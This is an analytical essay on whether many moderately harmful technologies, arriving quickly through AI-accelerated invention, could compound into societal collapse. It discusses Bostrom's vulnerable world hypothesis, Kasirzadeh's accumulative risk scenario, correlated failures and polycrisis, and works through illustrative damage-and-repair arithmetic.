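# Cumulative and compounding damage from many moderately harmful technologies under AI-accelerated discovery

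## The urn of inventions and the worry about many moderate harms

Cumulative technological damage is harm that builds up across many inventions, none of which would be a catastrophe alone. Most writing on dangerous technology is about single inventions that could cause a catastrophe, such as a pathogen that kills billions or a bomb that anyone could build at home. But if artificial intelligence (AI) greatly speeds up research, a society might have to absorb many moderately harmful technologies within a few years. It might fall behind on repairing the damage, then collapse in a war, pandemic or financial crash that it would once have survived. Few authors have argued for this whole sequence, so anyone who wants to assess it has to piece it together, starting with the metaphor of an urn of inventions.

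### White, gray and black balls

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and once drawn it cannot be put back. White balls are beneficial, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy.

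Bostrom's main illustration is nuclear fission. An atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make, and only nine states have such weapons. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any bright science student could have destroyed a city, and out of billions of people some would have done it, whether from hatred, for ransom or to see what happened. Bostrom classifies the real bomb as a gray ball, but one this easy to make would have been black.

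Gray is therefore a very wide category, ranging from nuclear weapons to leaded gasoline and asbestos. Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives the last two as examples of inventions that a society may ban without banning the basic science behind them. "Many moderate harms" could mean a dozen new technologies on the scale of asbestos or a dozen on the scale of nuclear weapons, which would be a much larger problem.

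Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. This means that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is roughly the world as it is. Police cannot reliably stop every person or small group from doing something that nearly everybody condemns. States have no dependable way of solving shared problems when their vital security interests are at stake. People also have varied motives. Many want money or status, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

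In his paper, "devastation" means a destructive event at least as bad as killing 15 per cent of all people alive or cutting global GDP by more than half for over a decade. This is a high bar. As a share of population, 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish Flu. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent at most, and output had largely recovered within a few years.

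The definition needs adjusting to cover cumulative damage. It refers to an event, and ten years of separate incidents with the same total toll would not strictly count as one. The natural remedy is to count total damage over a stated period. The definition also measures size and duration but doesn't require permanence. A world that lost half its output for eleven years and then rebuilt everything would still meet it, so whether damage is devastating and whether it is unrecoverable are separate questions.

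Bostrom also remarks that the cumulative effect of invention on the human condition has so far been "overwhelmingly positive". World population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and in the last two centuries incomes, living standards and life expectancy have all risen. This counts against the worry about gray balls, because people drew a great many of them over the same period and still became richer and longer-lived. But these are long-run totals at the historical pace of invention. They are compatible with bad decades, and they don't show what would happen if a century's worth of gray balls came out in ten years. White balls, such as vaccines and better locks, would presumably come out faster too, so speed alone doesn't determine whether people would end up better or worse off.

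### Small harms that already add up

Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability involve accumulated harm. One arises when it is extremely easy to cause a moderate amount of harm. Civilization would survive one person destroying a city with a homemade hydrogen bomb, but not hundreds of people doing so, even if they didn't know of each other. He illustrates the other type with a worse version of global warming, in which many actors each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging and the combined effect is devastating. This is the closest he comes to describing many technologies doing harm together, since greenhouse gases come from industry, transport, farming and power generation. But the sum of these emissions is easy to define because they all add to a single quantity in the atmosphere, while fraud, blackouts and poisoned water have no common unit.

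In another of his cases, "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons. He thinks this might not amount to a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably escape destruction, although a well-resourced terrorist group would become a much greater threat. In a hypothetical extension of this case, the device arrives in the same five years as a cheap method of wrecking power grids and a crop disease that a small laboratory can make. Each of the three might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability when judged alone, and the typology has no rule for judging them together.

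The urn metaphor is part of the problem because it gives each ball a fixed color. Bostrom acknowledges the metaphor's limits and suggests tying some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of scuffling prospectors. These changes affect which balls come out and when, but not their colors. Nielsen makes the more radical point that a technology's destructive power depends partly on its surroundings. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and building laws. If Nielsen is right, a ball's color depends on its surroundings too, so a gray ball can darken when the arrangements that kept it manageable stop working. David Manheim's related fragile world hypothesis holds that growing technological complexity makes civilization itself easier to break.

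### Hazard, vulnerability, resilience and state capacity

Disaster research has standard terms for a danger (hazard) and for the condition of whatever it strikes (vulnerability). A United Nations expert working group (2016) defined a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption, such as a frayed cable behind a sofa. Vulnerability is the set of conditions that make people or property more susceptible to a hazard, such as the lack of a smoke alarm in the apartment. The working group excluded armed conflict from its hazards and left it to humanitarian law, but an account of dangerous inventions has to include it, since some of them will be weapons.

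Resilience is the capacity of a system to absorb a disturbance and keep its basic functions. After a house fire, a family with insurance and relatives nearby sleeps elsewhere for a month, while the parents still go to work and the children still go to school. The United Nations definition also includes recovering "in a timely and efficient manner". Because the speed of recovery matters so much to cumulative damage, this report uses a separate term for it, the repair rate, which is the share of existing damage that a society repairs in a year.

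The same vocabulary includes "extensive disaster risk", the risk from frequent, low-severity events such as recurring local floods and landslides. The United Nations group observes that where disasters are frequent, their effects on a community "could be cumulative, or become chronic". Disaster officials already recognize that damage can accumulate, but it is contested whether new technologies could cause this in capable states within a few years.

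State capacity is a term from political science. In *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions* (2021), Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman define it as a state's ability to perform its core functions: protecting against external threats, keeping internal order, providing the administration and basic infrastructure that an economy needs, and raising revenue. A city has it on a small scale if it can collect property tax, pay fire inspectors with the money, and make landlords follow the inspectors' orders.

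That example uses all three dimensions that Hanson and Sigman distinguish: extractive (getting revenue), coercive (enforcing) and administrative (organizing). They expected the three to support one another, and found them strongly interrelated in estimates for states from 1960 to 2015. They are related because collecting tax takes good records, trustworthy officials and some means of enforcement, all of which cost money. Damage to one dimension might therefore spread to the others. But a strong association does not prove that it will, and a state may lose revenue for a time without losing its ability to enforce or organize.

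### The accumulative hypothesis

The closest existing argument about damage that builds toward collapse concerns AI itself. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) starts from the usual meaning of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, AI would cause such a catastrophe abruptly, through a large-scale event caused by a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event and not "any combination of events that is bad in sum".

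Her accumulative hypothesis is about such combinations. Smaller disruptions caused by AI build up and gradually weaken the resilience of the whole system, until a triggering event brings on an irreversible collapse. On the decisive path, a single superintelligence causes the harm, its effects reach nearly everywhere, and events move quickly in one direction. On the accumulative path, many AI systems do local damage, which spreads through particular clusters of institutions and interacts with other damage, while the whole system becomes less able to correct itself.

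Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which a blackout triggers a collapse that earlier damage made possible. Synthetic propaganda has made public discussion nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, private laboratories develop deadlier pathogens with AI's help, surveillance is everywhere, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots follow, and the public is very hard to calm because it has learned to distrust everything it sees. Governments absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

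She presents the scenario as a thought experiment and calls for simulations to validate and refine the hypothesis. She also answers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without causing extinction or permanent loss. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but it does little to show that the harm would be irreversible, because the economies and supply chains it disrupted did not collapse for good.

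Petr Jedlička (2026) also objects, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that feedback in Kasirzadeh's account only ever makes things worse and that society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, although history is full of people who organized, resisted and changed course. This is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, and she lists as an open question how to tell when stabilizing feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. But in her 2040 scenario the remedies do fail one after another, because the story requires it. Universal basic income, for instance, fails because of political constraints and corporate resistance to tax. Jedlička is right that nothing in the scenario shows that the remedies had to fail.

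Kasirzadeh's scope is also different. She writes about harms from AI systems, including manipulation, errors, and their use in attacks and surveillance. The worry about gray balls covers every technology that AI helps people invent, including a new toxin or a cheap weapon that contains no AI. The pathogens she discusses fit both categories, but most of her examples do not. The structure of her argument still applies to the wider worry, but the evidence for that worry has to come from elsewhere.

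Later work has not filled the gap. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies accumulative risk under gradual loss of control, and the pathway it models is AI displacing human labor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites the accumulative hypothesis as related work but focuses on people's declining influence over the economy, culture and the state, which could happen even if every power station and hospital kept operating.

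### The argument in five premises

Put together, the urn and the accumulative hypothesis yield an argument about gray balls that neither source makes in full:

1. AI speeds up invention, so many moderately harmful technologies arrive within a few years.
2. Their harms overlap, falling on the same people, infrastructure or responding institutions.
3. Damage arrives faster than society repairs it.
4. Unrepaired damage lowers state capacity and resilience.
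5. A shock that society could once have survived then becomes unrecoverable.

The conclusion depends on all five. If invention continues at its old pace, the long, mostly good record of past technology remains a fair guide. If the harms fall on separate people and institutions, each institution can deal with its own share. If repair keeps up, even heavy and overlapping harms do no lasting damage. A backlog of repairs may be expensive without making a government less able to govern. Finally, a weakened society may suffer terribly in the next crisis and still rebuild.

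A long chain of premises is weaker than it seems, because a person can find every premise more likely than not and still think the conclusion improbable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the first of five premises a probability of 80 per cent, and each later one 80 per cent assuming the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent a step, it is about 8 per cent.

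On the other hand, the chain loops back on itself, because lower state capacity (premise 4) slows repair, which makes premise 3 easier to satisfy the following year. Damage can therefore compound, meaning that existing damage makes later damage larger or its repair slower, rather than only accumulate because new damage arrives before old damage is repaired. With enough compounding, a temporary backlog could become self-sustaining.

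Premise 5 is the strongest of the premises. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines irreversible civilizational collapse as the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or restore a viable human future, even if people remain alive. The paper adds that severe disruption is a weaker claim than any permanent endpoint, and the first four premises support at most severe disruption. "Unrecoverable" also means little without a time horizon and a place. Historians can use past cases to test the claim that one country will fail to regain its earlier capacity within fifty years, but no number of failed states would establish the far larger claim that humanity will never regain its own.

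## How moderate harms from different technologies combine

Ten moderately harmful inventions might do ten times the damage of one, far more, or somewhat less, depending largely on whether their harms overlap, as premise 2 of the argument requires. Moderate harm from a single technology can also grow into a disaster, but this is a separate case that is easy to confuse with the combined harm from several technologies discussed here.

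### Four routes from moderate harm to disaster

A single technology can cause a great many incidents if it is easy enough to use. Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the few people willing to destroy civilization are extremely likely to devastate it. To meet this definition, a technology that does less damage per incident must be easier to use.

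Bostrom's two nuclear examples show the trade-off between how easy a technology is to use and how much harm each use does. With "easy nukes", hundreds of people would each destroy a city. Killing 15 per cent of the people alive today, about 1.2 billion, would take roughly 250 bombs if each killed everybody in a city of five million. "Moderately easy nukes" would each take five people a year to make, and the explosions would be fewer and smaller. But if the same effort could produce a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, Bostrom counts that as a Type-1 vulnerability, because a single success would be enough for devastation.

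People who don't want to hurt anyone can also cause devastation, if many of them have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up. Bostrom calls this a Type-2b vulnerability. In his "worse global warming" example, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, and temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. There would be no problem if only one person in a million drove, whereas one in a million is enough to cause devastation in his "easy nukes" scenario. He also imagines a version with chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer and also trap heat, in which industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was large but delayed.

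The argument about gray balls concerns many technologies that each do moderate harm. Suppose that within five years a country gets software that clones voices for fraud, a cheap tool for breaking into power stations, and an industrial solvent that turns out to poison groundwater. The fraudsters want money and the saboteurs want destruction, while the solvent's manufacturers made a mistake. None of the three would devastate the country on its own.

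Bostrom's general hypothesis covers this case because it refers to "a set of capabilities", which can have many members. His specific types fit less well. Type-1 requires "some technology", in the singular. Type-2b requires only "some level of technology", so different actors could perhaps do different slightly damaging things, but they all need an incentive with wide appeal, which excludes the saboteurs. The general hypothesis therefore covers a mixture of greed, malice and carelessness, but neither of these types does.

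Useful technologies can also build up dependence without harming anybody at first. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), calls this a "fifth possibility" alongside Bostrom's four types. (The remaining two of those types are powerful actors with an incentive to use devastating weapons, and a discovery that accidentally devastates the world.) In his scenario, white and gray balls accumulate until civilization is so fragile that it collapses by default unless strong forces push the other way. This could happen even if the urn contains no black ball.

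Manheim's example is farming. The old family farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from a neighbor when something failed. A modern dairy farm may keep its inventory and orders on a software company's servers, and if those go down, the farmer may be unable to feed the cows. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not yet critical. An expert on food and water security interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025) similarly said of AI in agriculture that relying too much on any one technique reduces resilience, and that a diversity of crops and tools restores it. Dependence matters for gray balls because it determines how much a moderate attack or accident can break.

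Counting incidents would miss some of this harm. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) study how harm accumulates within one technology, conversational AI, where every answer may be acceptable and the pattern still harmful. In their example, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted, and gets sympathetic reassurance each time. Repetition may make a claim more believable, and details shared for separate tasks may reveal more once combined. The order of events also matters, because a later answer can correct an earlier mistake. Li and colleagues present these as mechanisms to investigate, not as established effects. If the harm from one product to one user is this hard to add up, the combined harm from twenty products with different victims will be even harder.

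### Four kinds of overlap, and a pair without any

Harms overlap most directly when they affect the same people. Asbestos and tobacco smoke together raise a worker's risk of lung cancer by much more than the sum of their separate effects. Harms can also compound financially. A family that has lost its savings to a voice-cloning scam may be unable to afford bottled water when a solvent contaminates its well.

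Technologies that harm different people may still strain the same emergency services. For example, ambulances take people injured by a new synthetic drug and people injured by a small explosive drone to the same emergency department. While the department has free beds, the total harm is the sum of the harms from each technology. Once it is full, each new patient delays care for the others, including heart attack patients whom neither technology harmed.

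Infrastructure often has a similar threshold. One group might use malicious software to shut down power stations while another uses drones to damage transformers on the same grid. Operators generally run a grid so that it can survive the sudden loss of any one large component. Two losses within an hour may cause a blackout that neither would have caused alone.

Public trust is harder to measure. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) suggests that several AI trends that are not catastrophic in themselves, such as unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda, might together produce deep public distrust of technology and regulation. Countries might then cooperate less well against other dangers, including synthetic biology and climate change. For example, if the poisonous solvent got into tap water, a resident who had seen a dozen convincing fake video announcements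 might ignore a real warning not to drink it. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues offer their version as a possibility and do not measure it. Fakes might also make people more careful, so that they check a warning with the water company.

Many pairs of harmful technologies hardly interact. Suppose a new ship paint poisons shellfish in harbors while scammers use cloned voices to defraud pensioners inland. Fisheries inspectors deal with the paint, and banks and police deal with the fraud. Neither technology damages the institutions that the other's victims need, and few pensioners will trust their bank less because shellfish were poisoned. Both harms reduce national income a little, but in a rich country this connects them only weakly, so the total damage is close to the sum of the two.

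The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of technologies. Five technologies make 10 pairs, while twenty make 190. If one pair in ten interacts, that is one interaction among five technologies and 19 among twenty. This is a reason to expect a burst of invention to do more harm than separate assessments of each invention would suggest, but it is not proof, because some interactions reduce harm. For example, people who have stopped answering strangers' calls because of one fraud are harder to reach with the next.

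### A system that needs all its parts

Manheim offers a basic model of how dependence multiplies risk. A system needs N parts, which fail independently of one another. Part i fails in a given year with probability Fi, so it survives with probability 1 − Fi. The whole system survives only if every part does, which means multiplying the survival probabilities. Its probability of failure is what remains:

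1 − ∏(1 − Fi)

If a system has twenty parts, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, its chance of surviving the year is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent, and its chance of failing is about 33 per cent. That is less than the sum of the separate chances (40 per cent) but far more than their average (2 per cent). With a hundred such parts, the chance of failure would be 87 per cent, so a chain of very dependable technologies can be undependable as a whole.

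The 33 per cent is the chance that at least one of the twenty parts fails in a given year. It would be the chance of collapse only if a country stopped whenever any part stopped, and countries are rarely like that. If the card network fails, shops can take cash for a day. In most of the years with a failure, only one part fails. If the parts are independent, the chance that five or more of the twenty fail in the same year is about 1 in 26,000, and the chance that at least half do is under two in a trillion.

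Manheim accepts this, calling the coincidence of several independent failures "vanishingly unlikely", and says that inevitable collapse depends on failures becoming more correlated or larger. He also thinks that failures must be fairly rare, because people would notice the danger if they were common and stop building on the systems that fail. Rare failures allow dependence to grow for years before anything exposes it.

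### Why correlated failures matter more

Correlated failures can make a system seem safer in most years while making a disaster much more likely. Suppose all twenty parts in the example now rely on one supplier, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, and every part fails if it does. Each part also has a 1 per cent chance of failing by itself, so its total risk is still about 2 per cent. The chance that at least one part fails drops from 33 to 19 per cent, because failures now tend to come in the same year. But the chance that all twenty fail together rises from practically zero to 1 in 100.

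Firms may depend on a common supplier without knowing it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from a single factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Manheim cites later research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing, which found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the supply chain. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) similarly argues that when firms buy AI from a few companies, no single firm can see the shared dependence from its own position.

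Technologies can also fail together without sharing a supplier. Computer processors from different makers had closely related security flaws, the best known of which is Spectre, because they all used the same technique of guessing which instructions would come next. Backups also often share the flaws of the systems they back up, because they are usually near copies. In an ecosystem, by contrast, several different species may fill one role.

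Manheim argues that firms let this happen because they can lose no more than their own existence, however much damage their failure does to others, so they spend less on reliability than would be best for everyone. Shared tools also appeal to each user individually. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a common scoring rule may seem best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than separate, less precise judgments would, because everyone then makes the same mistakes.

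AI-driven invention could add another source of correlation, since similar models may make similar mistakes in whatever they help design. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which five coding agents running on 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many failures appeared in several versions. The paper also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as they become more capable.

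Buying AI models from several companies may not do much to prevent them from failing together. In simulated financial markets with misleading information, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found errors five to seven times those of a baseline with only random noise, because the AI traders failed together. Adding models from more providers did not address the main cause. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), on US banks, therefore seems too optimistic in its formula for the correlation between two banks' AI-driven decisions, where the part due to AI disappears if the banks share no vendor. All of this evidence comes from software and simulations, so extending it to pesticides or medical devices that AI helps to design is speculative.

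Deliberate attacks are correlated because attackers choose when to carry them out. A government at war might use malware against the power grid, drones and fake video in the same week because they do more damage together. Assuming independence is therefore a poor starting point for weapons, though it is a reasonable one for accidents with unrelated products.

### The MISTER scenario, link by link

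Kasirzadeh calls her 2040 scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after its five groups of harms: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. In *Global polycrisis*, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) object to the phrase "perfect storm" in general because it suggests a temporary coincidence. Kasirzadeh uses it to mean that the harms make one another worse, which is closer to their own view. Whether they would depends on the links between the scenario's events, some of which are much better supported than others.

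| Link in the scenario | Evidence or precedent | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals turn household devices into networks that attack power grids | Hackers have already disabled city services to extort money, as Bostrom notes | One operation can hit grids on three continents at once |
| The attack causes continent-wide blackouts | The failure of one power station can spread through a grid | Several largely separate grids all fail, and engineers cannot restart them quickly |
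| The blackouts crash financial markets | In the 2010 Flash Crash, trading algorithms briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value | Prices do not recover, and central banks cannot stop the fall |
| Economic collapse leads to riots | The 2008–09 financial crisis interacted with rising food prices and political unrest, according to Lawrence and colleagues | The unrest is severe enough to stop repairs |
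| Distrust from years of fake media keeps governments from restoring order | Liu and colleagues suggest a similar effect | Its size, and that people do not rally in an emergency |
| Small errors in AI systems grow and spread to hospitals and communications | AI traders failed together in simulated markets | Other AI systems behave in the same way under stress |
| Governments stop cooperating and regional conflicts become larger wars | The scenario gives no specific precedent | Nearly the whole link |

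The early links in Kasirzadeh's scenario are the best supported, although each precedent was smaller or shorter than the scenario requires. In the Flash Crash, for example, automated trading spread a failure quickly, but the market also recovered quickly. For the later links, she relies on the general idea that weakened systems fail together. Her last step, from global disorder to irreversible collapse, corresponds to premise 5 and needs evidence of its own.

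Some of the background harms have little to do with the collapse. Kasirzadeh supports her worry about AI-designed weapons with research in which a drug-discovery company tested whether its methods could produce compounds like the nerve agent VX, but nobody in the scenario releases a chemical or biological weapon. Surveillance and lost rights may deepen public distrust, but the blackout, the crash and the riots could all happen without them. Of the harms in the acronym, only cyberattacks, unstable markets and manipulated media clearly combine.

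Until someone checks models of this feedback against historical data, as Kasirzadeh proposes, MISTER is useful mainly as a list of links to investigate.

### Amplification and polycrisis

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) describes the general process without tying it to AI. In the paper, "amplification" is the process by which a hazard causes a catastrophe much larger than its direct impact. For example, when a single container ship, the Ever Given, got stuck and blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the lost trade was worth billions of dollars. Unlike vulnerability, which exists beforehand, amplification starts only once something has gone wrong.

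Damage can be amplified in several ways. In a cascade, each failure causes the next. A shock may also push a system past a tipping point, after which the system's own feedback carries it further. Or two hazards may coincide and do more damage than they would have done separately, which is closest to the worry about gray balls (moderately harmful technologies). If two technologies would each cost a city $1 billion separately but $3 billion in total when they strike together, the extra $1 billion is amplification.

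Arnscheidt and colleagues think the potential for this has grown because the world is more interconnected, has less diversity to fall back on, and relies on technical systems that no individual fully understands. The food supply is an example of all three, since it increasingly depends on a few staple grains, a few companies and countries, and large-scale fertilizer production and machinery. They accept that these changes also brought large benefits, including higher yields.

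Lawrence and colleagues pay more attention to sequence in their polycrisis model. A slow stress builds up over years or decades and weakens whatever keeps a system stable. A trigger, lasting days or months, then pushes the system into crisis. In 2008 the stresses included opaque financial products based on overvalued housing, and banks whose balance sheets depended on one another. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The crisis ended when central banks rescued major commercial banks, cut interest rates and supplied enormous amounts of money.

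A polycrisis is a set of causally entangled crises in several global systems that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. The crises can stem from a common stress, as when an aging population strains both health care and the economy. A single event can also set off several crises, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine did in energy and food. One crisis can cause another in a domino effect, or two crises can keep worsening each other in a feedback loop.

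This model is useful for gray balls because it includes technologies that do harm without causing a dramatic incident. Years of voice-cloning fraud would be a stress because they would drain savings and trust, while a successful attack on the grid would be a trigger. Some inventions could be both, such as a hacking tool that criminals use every week for extortion and a hostile state uses once to shut down a region.

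The two accounts complement each other, as Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge. They admit that it is hard to describe risk as hazards with probabilities when hazards interact, trigger one another or move slowly, and they suggest that the polycrisis model can help. But they keep the language of risk because it allows a clear discussion of worst cases. They study catastrophes on the scale of a tenth of humanity dying, whereas a polycrisis can be far less severe. The polycrisis model is therefore better for tracing how damage from several technologies might combine, and the work on catastrophic risk is better for examining how bad the result could get.

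Neither account contains an estimate of how often moderate harms amplify one another. Lawrence and colleagues are confident that today's crises are connected, but say that exactly how "remains unclear". They criticize the World Economic Forum's maps of global risks for showing which risks tend to appear together instead of which risks cause others. They also acknowledge that one crisis may dampen another. For example, a stock market crash might cause a communications outage that slows panic selling.

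### How connection protects against small losses

An important objection is that connection also helps people absorb losses. A town that loses its crop can buy grain from elsewhere, and an insurer can pay for one burned factory out of the premiums of a thousand others. Arnscheidt and colleagues agree that interconnection makes a system less susceptible to small shocks, but more susceptible to large ones. They borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them all together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall together.

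A hypothetical example shows the same trade-off. Ten towns can each cope with 10 units of damage a year. If three of them suffer 20 units each, those three fail when every town is on its own. If the towns share everything, they can cope with 100 units in total, so the 60 units of damage cause no failures. Suppose instead that six towns suffer 20 units each. On their own, those six fail and the other four are untouched. If the towns share everything, they face 120 units of damage with a capacity of 100, and all ten fail if the shared system breaks down completely.

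This objection is especially strong against the worry about gray balls, because connected societies absorb moderate losses best. The shared system also need not collapse. The towns could agree to stop sharing once their common reserve ran low, and engineers can design networks to isolate a failure. Manheim himself says that modern computer networks are robust because people designed them that way, though he adds that nobody should expect such resilience in a system not built for it. Moderate harms would therefore bring down a connected society only if many of them occurred close together, before it could rebuild its common reserve.

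## The arithmetic of repeated damage and incomplete repair

Whether harms come too close together depends on how quickly a society repairs itself. A simple model can show the main possibilities. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the logic and are not estimates for any real country.

### Damage with a steady repair rate

Let D be the damage a society carries at a given time, on a scale from 0 (everything works) to 100 (nothing works). A single scale leaves out a lot, but the arithmetic requires one. Each year, λ new incidents occur and each adds m points, so new incidents add λm points a year. The society also repairs a share r of the existing damage every year.

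Suppose two incidents a year add 2 points each, and the society repairs half of its existing damage each year. Starting from zero, it has 4 points of damage after one year. In the second year it repairs 2 of these and suffers 4 more, which leaves 6. The next totals are 7, 7.5 and 7.75. Damage levels off at 8, because half of 8 is 4, so repair then equals the inflow. In general:

λm = rD, so D = λm/r

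Doubling the number of incidents, doubling the damage from each, or halving the repair rate would each raise the settled level from 8 to 16. These effects multiply, so a society with twice as many incidents and half the repair rate would settle at 32.

Premise 3 of the argument, that damage arrives faster than society repairs it, is therefore weaker than it sounds. If society repairs half the backlog each year, the amount repaired rises as the backlog grows, until it matches the new damage. With 12 points of new damage a year, three times the original inflow, the backlog would settle at 24. Society would be worse off but stable, and the backlog would return to 24 after any shock that left society able to repair at all. For the backlog to keep growing, something has to weaken repair itself.

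### When damage slows repair

Damage might weaken repair in many ways. Electricians cannot reach a substation if the roads are closed, and a city that has lost its tax records cannot easily pay them. A simple way to represent this is to let the repair rate fall in a straight line from 0.5, when there is no damage, to zero when D is 100:

r = 0.5(1 − D/100)

The number of points repaired each year is this rate times D. It rises from 4.5 when D is 10 to 10.5 when D is 30, peaks at 12.5 when D is 50, then falls to 10.5 at 70 and 4.5 at 90. More damage at first means more repair because there is more to fix, but when D is above 50, the loss of repair capacity outweighs that effect.

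Damage stays level where repair equals inflow:

0.5D(1 − D/100) = λm

Multiplying out and rearranging gives a quadratic equation, D² − 100D + 200λm = 0, with the solutions

D = 50 ± √(2500 − 200λm)

The lower solution is stable. If damage rises slightly above it, repair exceeds the inflow and brings damage back down. The higher solution is a tipping point. If damage rises slightly above it, repair falls short of the inflow, so damage grows and reduces repair further.

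| Yearly inflow (λm) | Damage settles at | Tipping point | Margin between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 91 | 82 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 12 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 12.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The margin is the largest sudden shock from which the society can recover while the usual inflow continues. As inflow rises, the margin shrinks slowly at first and then very fast. Raising inflow from 4 to 8 reduces the margin by 22 points, raising it from 8 to 12 reduces the margin by another 40, and a further half point of inflow removes the remaining 20.

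A war or an earthquake might add 25 points of damage at once. At an inflow of 4, damage jumps from 9 to 34 and then falls back. At an inflow of 12, the same shock raises damage from 40 to 65, which is past the tipping point, and it never comes back down by itself.

The decline after such a shock would be hard to recognize. At 65 points of damage, the society repairs 11.4 points a year while 12 new points arrive, so damage grows by only 0.6 points in the first year. It reaches 69 after five years and 100 in the fourteenth year, with most of the rise coming in the last four years.

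This slowness also leaves time to reduce the inflow. Damage stays below 91, the tipping point for an inflow of 4, for the first twelve years, so the society recovers if the inflow drops back to 4 in that time. If the drop comes immediately after the shock, damage falls from 65 to below 12 in about nine years. Even at 96 points of damage, the society would eventually recover if the inflow stopped completely. "Unrecoverable" in this model therefore means unrecoverable at a given inflow. The exception is damage of exactly 100, from which the society cannot recover at any inflow, partly because the formula leaves out help from abroad.

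If inflow exceeds 12.5 points a year, damage has no stable level, because repair never exceeds that rate. Collapse may still take decades. At an inflow of 13, a society that began with 9 points of damage would take about 55 years to reach 100, because damage would rise slowly for decades in the middle of the scale. At an inflow of 20, it would take nine years.

A short burst of damage can therefore exceed the limit without causing collapse. Suppose the inflow jumps from 4 to 20 for five years, adding 100 points of damage. The same 100 points spread over 25 years would have left damage steady at 9. In the burst, damage climbs to 59, but the society recovers if the inflow then returns to 4. It would also recover after eight years at 20, with damage at 87, but not after nine. If the inflow fell back only to 12, the society would not recover after six years at 20. The severity of a burst of harmful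 inventions depends heavily on what follows it.

### How much depends on the repair formula

The tipping point comes entirely from the assumption that damage slows repair. With an inflow of 12 and a steady repair rate of one half, damage settles at 24 and there is no tipping point. People might also work harder in an emergency. If the repair rate rose with damage, as 0.5(1 + D/100), damage would settle at only 20 with the same inflow. Damage settles at 40 if it slows repair, and only this assumption creates a risk of runaway damage. Evidence on how countries have recovered from disasters is a better guide than algebra to which assumption is closest to the truth.

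A more realistic formula might let damage slow repair only up to a point. Some repair usually continues even in a badly damaged country, because families rebuild their own houses and foreign engineers arrive. If the repair rate declines as before but never falls below 15 per cent a year, the 25-point shock at an inflow of 12 still pushes damage past 60. The society survives with most things broken, because damage stops rising at 80, where annual repair (15 per cent of 80) equals the inflow.

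Getting out of that state takes more than undoing whatever led to it. Cutting the inflow from 12 to 11 would only lower damage from 80 to 73. The inflow has to fall below 10.5 before damage drops all the way back, even though the society was stable at an inflow of 12 before the shock. This seems a better picture of a failed state than damage rising to 100, and it makes permanent loss depend on whether anyone can reduce the inflow far enough.

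### Worn machines and harvested fish

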